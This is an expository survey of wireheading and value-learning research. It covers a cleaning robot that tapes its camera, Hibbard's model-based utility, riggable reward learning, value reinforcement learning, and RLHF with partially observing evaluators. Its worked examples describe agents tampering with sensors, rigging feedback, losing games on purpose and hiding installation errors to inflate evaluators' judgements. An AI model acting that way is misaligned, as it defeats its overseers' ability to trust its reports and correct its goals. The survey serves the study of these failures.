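Ten steps of cleaning are worth 10 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) = 8. Taping at the first step and then doing nothing is worth 10 × 0.1 = 1. Counting 1s gave cleaning 8 and taping 9, so the new function reverses the ranking without a rule against tape. If the robot later peeled the tape off, its readings would count in full again.

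### What Dewey's argument assumes

The function U has to be accurate about how reliable the sensors are. Suppose it wrongly assigns probability q to the taped lens working normally. A reading of 1 then counts as q + 0.1(1 − q), and the taped run is worth 1 + 8.1q. This exceeds 8 only if q is above 0.86, or about 0.78 in a very long run, so the error about tape can be quite large before the robot uses it. But the robot can choose any way of blocking the camera, and one badly overrated method is enough. If U assigns too high a probability to the camera working normally behind a mirror, the robot can use a mirror, even if the probabilities for tape, stickers and paint are accurate.

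Tampering also has to leave a trace. The taping command does, but the robot could instead open a window and wait for a leaflet to blow over the lens. The readings would still suggest that the lens was blocked. If the robot does nothing, a bare lens would produce nine readings of 1 in a row with probability 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. Even if U gave a blocked lens a prior probability of only one in 10,000, those readings would make it about 100,000 times as likely as a bare one.

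This evidence disappears if the robot keeps cleaning behind the leaflet, because cleaning with a clear lens produces nine 1s in a row about 13 per cent of the time. The probability of a blocked lens would then stay below one in a thousand. The floor would still be clean on eight steps in ten, so blocking the lens would do little harm. It would do more harm if the robot could issue the cleaning command with its brush switched off and U didn't account for that.

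Finally, the function has to infer things the sensors don't show, such as the state of a cellar with no camera. It can always compute an expected value, but that value may depend entirely on the prior, as in the two-houses example. If the designer got the prior wrong, the robot will keep acting on the mistake.

The designer has to meet all three requirements when writing the function, before the robot has seen anything. A robot with three actions and a one-bit camera has 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible histories of ten steps. Nobody could rate these one by one, so U has to contain a general method of inference. If that method is worse than the one the agent uses for its predictions, the agent can find plans that it predicts will mislead U. Dewey proposed letting the agent learn which utility function is right, while Hibbard proposed computing the utility from the agent's own model of the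 world.

### Hibbard's two steps

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Hibbard starts from how people judge things they can't see. He can't see or hear his dogs, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he is satisfied that they are reasonably happy. He is evaluating his mental model of the dogs, not his current observations. A film on television changes what he observes, but he knows it is make-believe, so it doesn't change his beliefs about the dogs.

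The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history. The model is a program that can behave randomly, and the agent picks the one that best explains the history:

λ(h) = arg max(q) P(h | q) ρ(q)

P(h | q) is the probability that program q would produce the inputs in h in response to the actions in h, and ρ(q) is the program's prior probability, which halves with each extra bit of length. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 at every step gives the inputs 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program three bits longer would have a smaller product ρ(q)P(h | q) even if it predicted all three inputs with certainty, because its prior is only 0.125 times as large.

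The agent then computes utility from the states of the chosen model, q₀. It can't observe these states, so it averages over them:

u(h) = Σ(z) P(z | h, q₀) u_q₀(h, z)

Here z is one possible history of the model's internal states, and u_q₀(h, z) is the utility if z is what happened. For the robot, z would record whether the floor was clean at each step, and the utility could be the number of clean steps. The formula has the same form as Hay's, and the learned model supplies the rule for inferring the world from h.

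A new agent has no model to compute utility from, so Hibbard gives it a temporary training utility that makes it explore and learn, then replaces this with the model-based utility at some later step M. The agent might choose M itself by checking how accurate its predictions have become. In many real settings it would have to keep learning after the switch, so the two utilities might alternate.

### A worked example

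Hibbard tests the design on two small artificial worlds. In one, a hidden bit s takes a new random value every four steps. The agent's only input is a bit that normally equals s, but the agent can replace this input with any value. This ability is a simple version of Ring and Orseau's delusion box. At each step the agent also guesses the next value of s, and it earns 1 if the guess is correct.

During training, the agent learns that s is distinct from its input. When it overrides the input for a step or two and then stops, the old value returns. Something outside the input must have stored that value, so the model needs a separate variable for it.

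With an accurate model and an unaltered input, the agent can predict s on three steps out of four. On the remaining step, s is random and the guess is right half the time. The average utility is

(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875

If the agent permanently overrode its input, it could no longer find out what s is, and its guesses would be right half the time. Its average utility would fall to 0.5, so it leaves the input alone. An agent that scored its input directly, with 1 point for each reading of 1, would override it at every step.

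However, the agent needs only one unaltered reading out of every four, the one just after s changes. It could override the other three without losing information, since it already knows what they would be. The example therefore shows that the agent won't blind itself permanently, but not that it will never alter its inputs. Hibbard similarly points out that once an agent has an accurate model of a deterministic environment, it can predict everything without observing it, so its utility function gives it no reason to keep its sensors working.

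The utility function has to depend on actions as well as observations. If it depended only on observations, it would assign the same utility to two runs with the same observations, even if the agent had overridden its input in one of them. An agent learns from its actions that overriding the input makes the input uninformative, and it needs the same information to recognize that a plan would have this effect.

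Hibbard states that the paper relies on examples and doesn't prove that any broad class of agents will avoid deluding themselves. Everitt and colleagues likewise note that it solves the delusion box problem only in specific cases.

### Why misleading itself gains the agent nothing

Hibbard's general explanation is that an agent will protect its view of the world because it needs accurate estimates to maximise a model-based utility. This is true when the agent needs its observations to choose well, as in the guessing game. But it doesn't explain the case of a robot that cleans at every step without using its camera, which still has no reason to stop cleaning to put tape over the camera.

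A standard fact about probability explains why. For any policy, let P(h) be the probability of a history under that policy and P(z | h) the probability of the hidden states given that history. Then

Σ(h) P(h) Σ(z) P(z | h) u(z) = Σ(z) P(z) u(z)

The left side is the score the agent expects to receive, and the right side is the utility it expects in the world itself, according to its model. They are equal because averaging the later estimates gives back the original one. If the robot expects the floor to be clean on one step in ten, nothing it does to the camera can raise the average estimate it expects. It can raise its expected score only by choosing a policy under which it expects the floor to be clean more often.

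This result depends on two details of the design. One is that the score is an average over the possible states. Suppose the designer instead gave the robot 1 point whenever the probability of a clean floor was above 0.75. With a bare lens, the probability is 1 on eight steps in ten and 0 on the other two, so ten steps of cleaning earn 8 points. If the robot tapes its lens and then cleans, the probability is 0.8 at every step after the first, and it earns 9 points. The robot would do best to tape its lens, because the probability then stays above 0.75 even on steps when cleaning fails.

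The other is that the agent must use the same probabilities for its predictions and its score, and those probabilities must cover every hypothesis it takes seriously. Hibbard's agent keeps only the most probable model. Suppose the robot in the two-houses example assigns probability 0.6 to the house where the command starts the floor-washing machine and 0.4 to the house where it tapes the lens. If the robot considers only the more probable house, the command seems to be worth 9 clean steps and cleaning is worth 8. Averaged over both houses, the command is worth only 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.8.

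Even when both conditions hold, the equation describes what the agent expects. If the agent's model wrongly predicts that a fan cleans the floor, it will switch on the fan. With a working camera, it would soon discover its mistake.

### Belief-based rewards

Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea to reinforcement learning with a belief-based reward, which evaluates the agent's beliefs about the state of the world instead of its latest observation. This changes the agent's incentives, as their causal diagrams help to show. If every path in a diagram from an observation to the reward passes through one of the agent's actions, the agent's only possible reason to influence the observation is to make it more informative about something else.

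If the robot could be rewarded for the actual state of the floor, the camera image would affect the reward only by affecting what the robot does next. The robot might then wipe its lens, but it would have no reason to tape over it. A reward computed from beliefs is slightly different because the image also affects the belief, which directly affects the reward. This second path doesn't pass through an action, so the rule about diagrams no longer excludes tampering. The equation above still excludes it, provided that the robot updates its beliefs correctly and can't edit them.

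### Mennen's variant of AIXI

The December 2012 proposal to apply AIXI's utility function to the program that generates the world came from Alex Mennen. Mennen (2012), in *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions*, starts from AIXI's usual formula. The rewards are the same for every program that fits a given history, so they can move inside the sum over programs. Mennen then replaces them with a utility that depends on the program q and the agent's actions:

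aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(xₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) Σ(q) U(q, a₁…aₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The inputs don't appear in U, because the program and the actions together determine everything that happens, including the inputs. Unlike Hibbard's agent, this one keeps every program that fits its history. For an agent that runs forever, Mennen adds a continuity condition like Wyeth and Hutter's, so that a best policy exists.

Heinisch (2013), in *Save the Princess*, proved that this form can express exactly the same preferences as a utility function over histories. Given Mennen's U, we can define the utility of a history as the weighted average over the programs that fit it:

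U(h) = Σ(q) U(q, a₁…aₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q)) / Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

For example, suppose only two programs fit the robot's history, one for each house, and the program for the taping house is two bits shorter. That program has four times the weight of the other, so issuing the command has a utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6. An agent that used this function of histories would make the same choices as Mennen's agent.

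With Mennen's form, the designer evaluates worlds and the formula calculates which worlds are likely, whereas with a function over histories the designer has to do both. The average divides by a number that no program can compute exactly, so even if a program can approach Mennen's U steadily from below, its estimates of the corresponding function over histories may have to go down as well as up. Heinisch tentatively preferred Mennen's form because of this difference in computability.

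Heinisch disputed Mennen's claim that no danger of wireheading remains. The designer still has to say which combinations of programs and actions involve a delusion box, so Heinisch called it "still the same problem, just phrased differently". Mennen replied that AIXI already considers both a program that really does something good and another that only sends the same inputs while doing something else. This reply is right about the agent's beliefs, but U has to give those two programs different values, which requires a way to tell what each one is doing.

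Heinisch's later post includes a proof that an agent with a "well-specified" utility function won't build a delusion box. It assumes that the designers have already identified every environment in which an action builds such a box, and have given that action a utility of 0 there. The agent then takes the action only if it is worth taking in other likely environments, where it does something useful. The post also describes a possible failure, in which the designers assign high utilities to actions they imagine will save a damsel in distress, and the agent saves a princess in Super Mario instead.

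### Finding the floor in the model

All these designs must connect the designer's words to the agent's model. In Hibbard's approach, the designer provides a specification, which could be text, pictures, a table of numbers or almost anything else. Once the agent has learned its model, a matching algorithm looks for the part that fits the specification. For a utility of "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", the algorithm has to find the parts of the model that correspond to John Smith and to his health. Hibbard assumes that such an algorithm exists and doesn't describe it. In his two examples, the specifications are short phrases such as "the environment variable that is observed", and the models have only a few variables.

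The main objection to model-based utility is that the designer has to specify what is valuable before anyone knows what the model will look like. The model might predict camera readings very well yet contain nothing that corresponds to a floor, or it might contain several variables that seem to. In a robot trained with its lens uncovered, one variable could track whether the floor is clean and another whether the camera is about to show a clean floor. Both fit every training example. If the algorithm picks the second, the robot will tape its lens, and using a model will not have prevented the problem.

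The way agents learn models adds to the difficulty. A reader of *Save the Princess* pointed out that when the world is too complex to simulate exactly, the agent has to use approximations. It selects these because they predict its inputs, and they need not be accurate about the things its utility function values. AIXI's preference for short programs has a similar effect. If leaving out the floor makes a program ten bits shorter without changing the inputs, the program gets 1,024 times the weight. But this preference doesn't always favour leaving things out. A program that simulates the physics of the whole house includes the floor without extra code, and would need extra code to stop simulating it when the lens is covered.

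Locating the things people value within a model is part of what Heinisch had called the really hard question. Hibbard accepts that his approach can't work in an arbitrary environment, and that an agent whose specification matches nothing will fail or have to keep searching. But he argues that this isn't a serious problem for agents built to act in the physical world, because their designers know it contains people, buildings, businesses and crops, and can describe them in detail. People also seem to learn a model first and then attach their motives to parts of it, as a child does with its mother.

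Hibbard adds that designers also need knowledge of the environment to write a good function of observations. Using a reward avoids this requirement only if the environment's reward signal reliably indicates what the agent should be doing, which is itself a strong assumption.

This is a good answer to the complaint that model-based utility requires special knowledge, but a weaker answer to the worry about matching. The designer of a cleaning robot can be sure that the house has a floor, but not that the robot's model will represent the floor in a form that an algorithm can find.

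In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) treat this as part of a larger problem. An agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so it can't hold a complete and accurate model of it. It has to use models at several levels of detail, which may contradict one another, and replace them as it learns. The paper uses Peter de Blanc's term "ontological crisis" for what happens when the things an agent values don't appear in a better model. For example, a robot might replace a model made of rooms and floors with one made of particles. If its utility function refers to "the floor", it then has to decide which particles count as the floor.

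Demski and Garrabrant also see some reason for optimism, because everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models, which describe things like tables and chairs. People's values were never about what tables are made of, so they survived the discovery that tables are made of atoms. An agent that kept its high-level model alongside the new one could perhaps do the same. Demski and Garrabrant don't say how to build such an agent, and they leave open what happens to values when the high-level model itself changes radically.

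### Looking for concepts in trained networks

Researchers can now test part of Hibbard's assumption by looking for known concepts inside trained neural networks. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact about the world from the network's internal activity.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, using only lists of moves and no images of the board. They trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activity. Linear probes got about 20 per cent of squares wrong, while more flexible probes got fewer than 2 per cent wrong. When the researchers changed the activity to represent a different board, the network's predictions generally changed to the moves that would be legal on that board. The network had therefore learned something about the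 board itself and was using it to make predictions, much as Hibbard's agent learns about the bit behind its input.

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong concepts. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes work well when trained to detect "my piece" and "the opponent's piece" instead of "black" and "white". An Othello expert would probably have written the specification in terms of colours, and a simple matching algorithm would have found no good match.

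Accurate predictions also don't guarantee that a model contains the expected concept. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict their positions well. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets. The laws that best described these force predictions looked nothing like Newton's, and they differed from one sample of solar systems to another. A utility function that referred to gravitational force would have had nothing reliable to match in this network.

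Training a probe requires examples with correct labels. In Othello, a program that follows the rules can supply the true board. For an agent in the real world, people would have to supply the labels, and they might be looking at the same camera images as the agent. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* by imagining an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the security camera will show. People train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about the diamond by reading the system's model. They can train it only on cases where they are confident of the answer.

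This training would reward both a reporter that outputs what the model represents about the diamond and one that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when something fools the person watching, such as a thief putting a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. Christiano and colleagues propose several ways to favour the first reporter, but for each one they describe a case in which training could still produce the second.

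## Learning the utility function from the inputs

The designer of an agent with a fixed observation-utility function has to get that function right before the agent has seen anything. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey proposes an agent called a value learner, which starts with a pool of candidate utility functions and uses its history as evidence about which one is right. Its designer doesn't have to know the right function in advance, but has to supply the candidates and a rule for weighing the evidence.

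### Choosing by a weighted average

At step k, the value learner chooses

aₖ = arg max(a) Σ(h) P(h | hₖ₋₁, a) Σ(U) U(h) P(U | h)

The outer sum covers every complete history h that could follow action a. The inner sum covers the candidate utility functions U, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one given h.

Suppose the cleaning robot's owner wants either a clean floor or a quiet house, and the robot doesn't know which. It has two plans:

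| Plan | Score if the owner wants a clean floor | Score if the owner wants quiet |
|---|---|---|
| A: vacuum | 8 | 2 |
| B: sweep | 5 | 6 |

If p is the probability that the owner wants a clean floor, vacuuming (plan A) has an expected score of 8p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 6p, and sweeping (plan B) has an expected score of 5p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − p. Vacuuming is better only when p exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. At p = 0.5 the robot sweeps, with an expected score of 5.5.

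The robot could also ask its owner. If the owner answers truthfully, the robot will vacuum after one answer and sweep after the other, for an expected score of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7. It would therefore give up as much as 1.5 points to find out. Asking is valuable because the formula uses the probabilities the robot will have at the end of each history, not the ones it has now. *Value learners and wireheading* gives the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but doesn't know whether its customer is at home or at work. If the drone judged every plan by its current half-and-half mixture of goals, both destinations would look equally good whatever it learned on the way, so it would have no reason to check.

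### Evidence about the goal is not the goal

Neither candidate function awards points for the owner's answers, so an answer matters to the robot only because it changes p and helps the robot choose a plan. An agent that received a reward whenever its owner said "well done" would try to hear those words as often as possible, even from a recording. A value learner that knows it is hearing a recording learns nothing from it, so p doesn't change.

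Averaging the candidate utility functions, each weighted by its probability given the history h, gives a single function of the history, Σ(U) U(h) P(U | h). A value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximiser whose utility function has this form, and it is only as safe as the rule P(U | h) that weights the candidates.

Dewey adds in a footnote that an agent can't purposely shift these probabilities, as long as they are well behaved. The reason is the same as for the robot scored on its beliefs about the floor. Whatever the agent does, its later estimates average out to its current one:

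Σ(h) P(h | a) P(U | h) = P(U)

This holds if both factors on the left come from one consistent model in which the agent's actions don't affect which utility function is correct.

Suppose the robot asks a leading question, "Shall I vacuum?" An owner who wants a clean floor always says yes, but an owner who wants quiet also says yes four times in five, out of politeness. With p = 0.5, the probability of a yes is 0.9. If the robot's rule accounts for politeness, a yes raises p only to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a no lowers it to 0. The average is still 0.5, as the footnote requires. Since 0.56 is below 4/7, the robot would sweep after either answer, so it gains nothing from the leading question and prefers a neutral one.

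Suppose the designer told the robot to take every answer at face value. The robot expects the leading question to earn 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.8, more than the 7 it expects from a neutral question. It therefore asks the leading question and often vacuums when the owner wanted quiet. The true expected score is 5.4, slightly lower than the score for sweeping without asking. The footnote fails here because the robot predicts the polite answers correctly but ignores politeness when it interprets them.

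Better inference doesn't help if the agent can change what people want. Suppose a drug makes people care only about getting more of the drug. If the robot's candidate utility functions describe what its owner will want tomorrow, the robot can make an easily satisfied candidate true by giving the owner the drug today. It would then be right about wishes it had caused. *Value learners and wireheading* suggests testing such designs by asking whether the agent would gain expected utility by pressing a magic button that could rewrite human brains. If it would, the design has a problem, even if the agent's only job is to label pictures.

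### Learning processes that an agent can rig

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) examines when some types of agent have a reason to manipulate the selection of their own values. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives precise definitions for agents that learn a reward function while trying to maximise it. In this setting, a reward function R scores a complete history.

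A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the average reward function it expects to end up with. Otherwise it is unriggable. The stricter condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, which means that it has the form

P(R | h) = Σ(μ) P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

Here the environment μ alone determines how likely each reward function is, and the history only provides evidence about the environment.

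Armstrong and colleagues' example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is worth 10 points to a child who should be a banker, and medicine is worth 1 point to a child who should be a doctor. The same rule can fall into any of the three classes, depending on what the child believes about the parents:

| What the child believes | Type of learning process | Effect of choosing a parent |
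|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but on either career | Uninfluenceable | None, as both reveal the same fact |
| Each parent's answer is like a separate coin flip | Unriggable, but influenceable | May change the answer, but not the odds |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | Decides the career |

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the rewards so that it gets a reward if the other side wins. The swap leaves the probability of being rewarded for a white win at one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

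An agent with a riggable learning process may accept a guaranteed loss. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point, a child who expects the parents to disagree will still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 points is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. But asking her is 1 point worse under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than another under every reward function it might learn. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes such a policy the best one.

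Their remedy is to base learning on what would have happened without the agent's influence. Suppose the designer tells an agent to maximise whatever reward function someone will write and put in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write its own function and put that in the envelope. If the designer instead specifies the function that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing from this forgery, because it gives no information about that function.

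Armstrong and colleagues used Q-learning to compare an ordinary learner with a counterfactual one in a small grid. Money and a stethoscope each lay one step from the start, in different directions. The father stood one step away and the mother two, and the agent lost 0.1 points for each move. The researchers defined the right career as the one the mother would name and set the counterfactual agent to use her answer.

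| Parents' answers | Ordinary learner's own estimate | Ordinary learner's true score | Counterfactual learner's true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the ordinary learner can already predict the mother's answer, but it walks to her anyway because only hearing the answer changes the reward function. In the second row, it avoids both parents. Until it asks, it gives each career a weight of one half, so it estimates that taking the money is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. In the third row, it asks the father because he is closer, and gets the wrong answer half the time.

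### Direct and counterfactual learning

Everitt and colleagues analyse two ways to make learning uninfluenceable. In one, called direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the reward function its user intends. It never observes this function, and treats everything the user provides as evidence about it. In one version of their grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent starts with a mistaken reward for rocks, and a user standing on one of the tiles will correct it. A direct learner that trusts the user goes straight to that tile. It would ignore a source it believed to be unreliable.

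Everitt and colleagues use their causal diagrams to show that a direct learner's only possible reason to influence the user's data is to make them more informative about the intended reward. This assumes that the data don't affect the reward or the rest of the world, and carry no other useful information. Seeking information can also be harmful, since an agent might forcefully interrogate its user.

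Direct learning also depends heavily on the likelihood, which is the probability of each piece of feedback under each intention. In the leading-question example, this is the chance that an owner who wants quiet will say yes. The agent can't learn the likelihood from data because it never sees the intended rewards, so the designer has to specify it. A designer might assume that people act roughly in line with their goals, but this assumption doesn't cover feedback that the agent has corrupted.

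Counterfactual learning does not need a likelihood. The agent predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. It can learn how users make corrections by watching them, provided that they would behave the same way in the counterfactual case. But the agent may ignore real corrections. For example, if the cleaning robot scratches a piano, its owner may forbid it to go near the piano again. If the robot's safe policy is to stay in its dock, it would predict no scratch and therefore no new rule.

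Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a broader drawback. The designer of an uninfluenceable learning process has to settle a great deal in advance, because a process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Even an instruction to "ask a parent" requires definitions of "asking" and "parent".

### Value reinforcement learning

An ordinary reward can also serve as evidence about the utility function. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) consider an agent that takes one action a, which leads to a state s. A person with the true utility function u\* observes the state and sends the reward u\*(s). The agent reads the reward from a sensor, which its action may have altered.

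The agent has two sets of beliefs, B and C. B is about what will happen. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will show reward r in that state. C is about the true utility function and gives each candidate u a prior probability C(u). Summing C(u) over the candidates that assign state s a utility of r gives C(r | s), the probability that an accurate sensor would show r in that state.

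When the agent receives a reward r in state s, it rules out every candidate that gives s a different utility. This leaves the updated probabilities C(u | s, r), and the value of an action is

V(a) = Σ(s, r, u) B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s)

On its own, this does not stop the agent from behaving like an ordinary reward-maximiser, because every remaining candidate gives s a utility of r, so their average is also r. Suppose a chess agent gives probability 2/3 to a utility function that assigns −1 to losing and 1/3 to one that assigns +1. Both assign 0 to a neutral position. If the agent loses and sets its sensor to always read +1, the only candidate that fits is the one that assigns +1 to losing. The agent therefore expects a utility of 1 from losing and altering its sensor, and 0 from the neutral position, so it loses on purpose.

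Everitt and Hutter prevent this with a constraint. The agent may take an action only if, in every state it could lead to, the two sets of beliefs agree about every reward:

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

Losing with the sensor fixed at +1 breaks the constraint, because the agent is certain that the sensor will show +1 but believes an honest sensor would have only a 1/3 chance of showing it. Losing with an honest sensor is allowed.

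Their theorem states that under this constraint the value of an action becomes

V(a) = Σ(s, u) B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

The sensor reading r no longer appears in the formula, so the agent can't gain by changing it. The proof starts with the probability that the agent expects to assign to u after seeing the reward, Σ(r) B(r | s) C(u | s, r), and replaces B(r | s) with C(r | s). Bayes' rule then reduces the sum to the prior, C(u). The same fact about averages supports Dewey's footnote, but here the constraint enforces it. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

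The constraint doesn't stop the agent from learning, because a particular reward can still change its beliefs. The designer doesn't have to list the actions that count as wireheading or search the agent's model for signs of a broken sensor. In a toy test with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions, an ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a state where its sensor was stuck at the highest reward. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states where its sensor was accurate.

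The result relies on three assumptions: B and C agree wherever the sensor is honest, at least one action satisfies the constraint, and the sensor stays honest unless the agent deliberately alters it. The first is the hardest to meet. In the toy test, the researchers derived C from B's predictions in two states where they knew the sensor was honest. Everitt and Hutter don't know how well the theorem holds if B and C agree only approximately. This matters for trained agents, because two learned estimates will rarely be identical. If B gave a reward a probability of 0.34 and C gave it 0.33, the constraint as written would forbid a harmless action.

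The theorem also covers only one action and one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer interactions to future work. They warn that some candidate utility functions may assign high utility to a broken sensor directly, in which case removing r from the formula doesn't help. The candidates assign utilities to states in the agent's model, so the designer still has to connect those states to real things like floors and chess positions.

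### Reward models trained on human judgements

AI developers already train systems on learned estimates of what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, and a neural network called the reward model learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. The usual assumption is that a person prefers output x to output y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(G(x) − G(y))))

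G is the person's true score for an output, and β measures how consistently the person picks the better of two outputs. At β = 1, the person picks the better output about 73 per cent of the time when its score is one point higher. If this formula is right and the person sees everything, enough comparisons determine G up to a constant, which is all an agent needs to find the best policy.

A value learner keeps a probability for each candidate utility function, whereas an ordinary reward model learns a single estimate from human judgements. Developers train the policy to maximise that estimate, so any mistakes in it become part of the policy's target. If they finish the reward model before training the policy, the policy can't influence what the model learns, but they can't correct the errors that the policy finds and exploits. If they keep collecting judgements, they can correct these errors,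 but as Armstrong and colleagues point out, the feedback itself becomes something the agent can optimise.

Some alignment researchers argue that general agents will need learned reward models because nobody can write a suitable function by hand. Suppose a designer wants an agent to make as many paperclips as possible. A function of the agent's observations would penalise it for looking away from its paperclips, and would stop working if the agent replaced its cameras. A function of the agent's internal model would avoid these problems, but it would need a way to find the paperclips in that model, as Hibbard's design does. A suitable function can be written by hand for chess and Go because their rules fix the possible states and what counts as winning.

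This is a strong practical case, though not a proof of impossibility. Its supporters also expect a planner that exploits errors in its reward model to act incoherently rather than competently pursue a strange goal, so the accuracy of the reward model would limit how much harm the agent could do. The drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues count against this, because the robots they trained on a faulty reward model opened the wrong drawer quite competently.

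### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The formula for human comparisons assumes that people judge what actually happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, by Lang, Foote and colleagues, studies what training produces when people can see only part of what happened. The evaluator in the paper forms beliefs about the hidden events and prefers whichever output has the higher expected score under those beliefs. Standard training then rewards the agent for how good its behaviour looks to the evaluator.

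Suppose an assistant that installs software can hide its error messages, and an installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6 points, a visible failure −2, and a hidden failure −3 because nobody knows to fix it. Installing openly is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. But an evaluator who sees an empty log can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried, which would be worth 0. If the evaluator gives a hidden failure probability q, hiding errors appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 3q = 3 − 1.5q. This is more than 2 whenever q is below 2/3, so training then favours hiding errors.

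Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for cases where an agent makes the evaluator overestimate its work more than the best policy would. They also describe overjustification, where the agent gives up real value to keep the evaluator from underestimating its work. Their example is a PhD student who spends a whole hour going through last week's work with an adviser, when 15 minutes would have left time to plan the next steps.

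"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if observations are deterministic and standard training leads to the wrong policy, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. The wrong policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, so the gap between apparent and true value must be larger for the wrong policy. This gap equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so it can grow only if the overestimate rises, which is deceptive inflation, or the underestimate falls, which is overjustification.

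Lang and colleagues then gave the learning algorithm a correct model of a simulated evaluator's beliefs. In four small tests where standard training had failed, the new method found the best policy in three, although they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the remaining test, the evaluator saw the same success message whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so the algorithm couldn't learn from the feedback whether those two cases had different values. If the feedback determines the goal, small mistakes in the model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred goal. But real evaluators' beliefs are hard to specify, and people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex system. Developers could instead add some expensive judgements from people who see everything, or let evaluators question the system about what it did.

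### People who are still learning or changing

Most methods for inferring goals from behaviour assume that the person acts nearly optimally. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes this assumption by studying a person who doesn't yet know the best actions and improves with experience. An observer sees only the person's situations and actions, and tries to infer the rewards behind them. For example, if the cleaning robot watched its owner learn to use a new mop, it shouldn't infer from puddles left by the first attempts that the owner wants a wet floor.

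A system that is learning a person's preferences may also change them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes the risk of "preference laundering", in which a personalised system gradually moves its user's preferences towards what is commercially or politically useful, and then appears to serve the user's wishes. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, such a system could rig its own learning process. The paper doesn't measure how often preference laundering happens.

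*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits based on meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about how their own preferences should develop. The system estimates a person's well-being from behaviour and feedback and tries to improve that well-being, but it may use only policies that respect these limits, such as a limit on how far it can shift the person's beliefs. Like Everitt and Hutter's constraint, these limits restrict the agent's actions instead of changing its goal. They are harder to specify, though, because almost any useful answer changes what someone believes, so the system would have to distinguish informing a person from manipulating them.

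## When the agent can change its own scoring function

An agent that runs on a computer stores its utility function in memory. If it can write to that memory, it could replace the function with one that gives every outcome the highest score. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would avoid doing this, because a system is more likely to achieve its goal if its future self still pursues that goal. Whether the argument holds for a particular agent depends on which utility function the agent uses to judge a future in which its function has changed.

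### The Simpleton Gambit

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring posed a thought experiment called the Simpleton Gambit in 2011. An agent can have the highest possible utility forever if it turns itself into a "simpleton", which takes the same default action at every later step.

On one reading, the world becomes as good as possible according to the agent's present function. Suppose the cleaning robot's utility is the number of steps on which the floor is clean, and someone promises to keep the floor spotless for ten steps if the robot reprograms itself to stand still. If the promise is genuine, accepting gives ten clean steps and cleaning gives eight, so the robot should accept. The short LessWrong wiki entry *Simpleton Gambit* points out the danger of accepting such an offer by mistake. If the promise is false, the floor is clean on only one step in ten, and the robot can no longer clean it. The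 robot should therefore accept only if the probability that the promise is genuine exceeds 7/9 (about 0.78).

On another reading, only the robot's scoring function changes, so every step scores 1 no matter what the floor looks like. This version tests whether an agent will keep its goal.

### Heinisch's three agents

Heinisch used the gambit in 2012 to compare three agents that know how their utility functions will change:

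- Agent 1 judges the whole future by its present function, and plans as if it will go on acting on that function.
- Agent 2 judges each step by the function it will have at that step.
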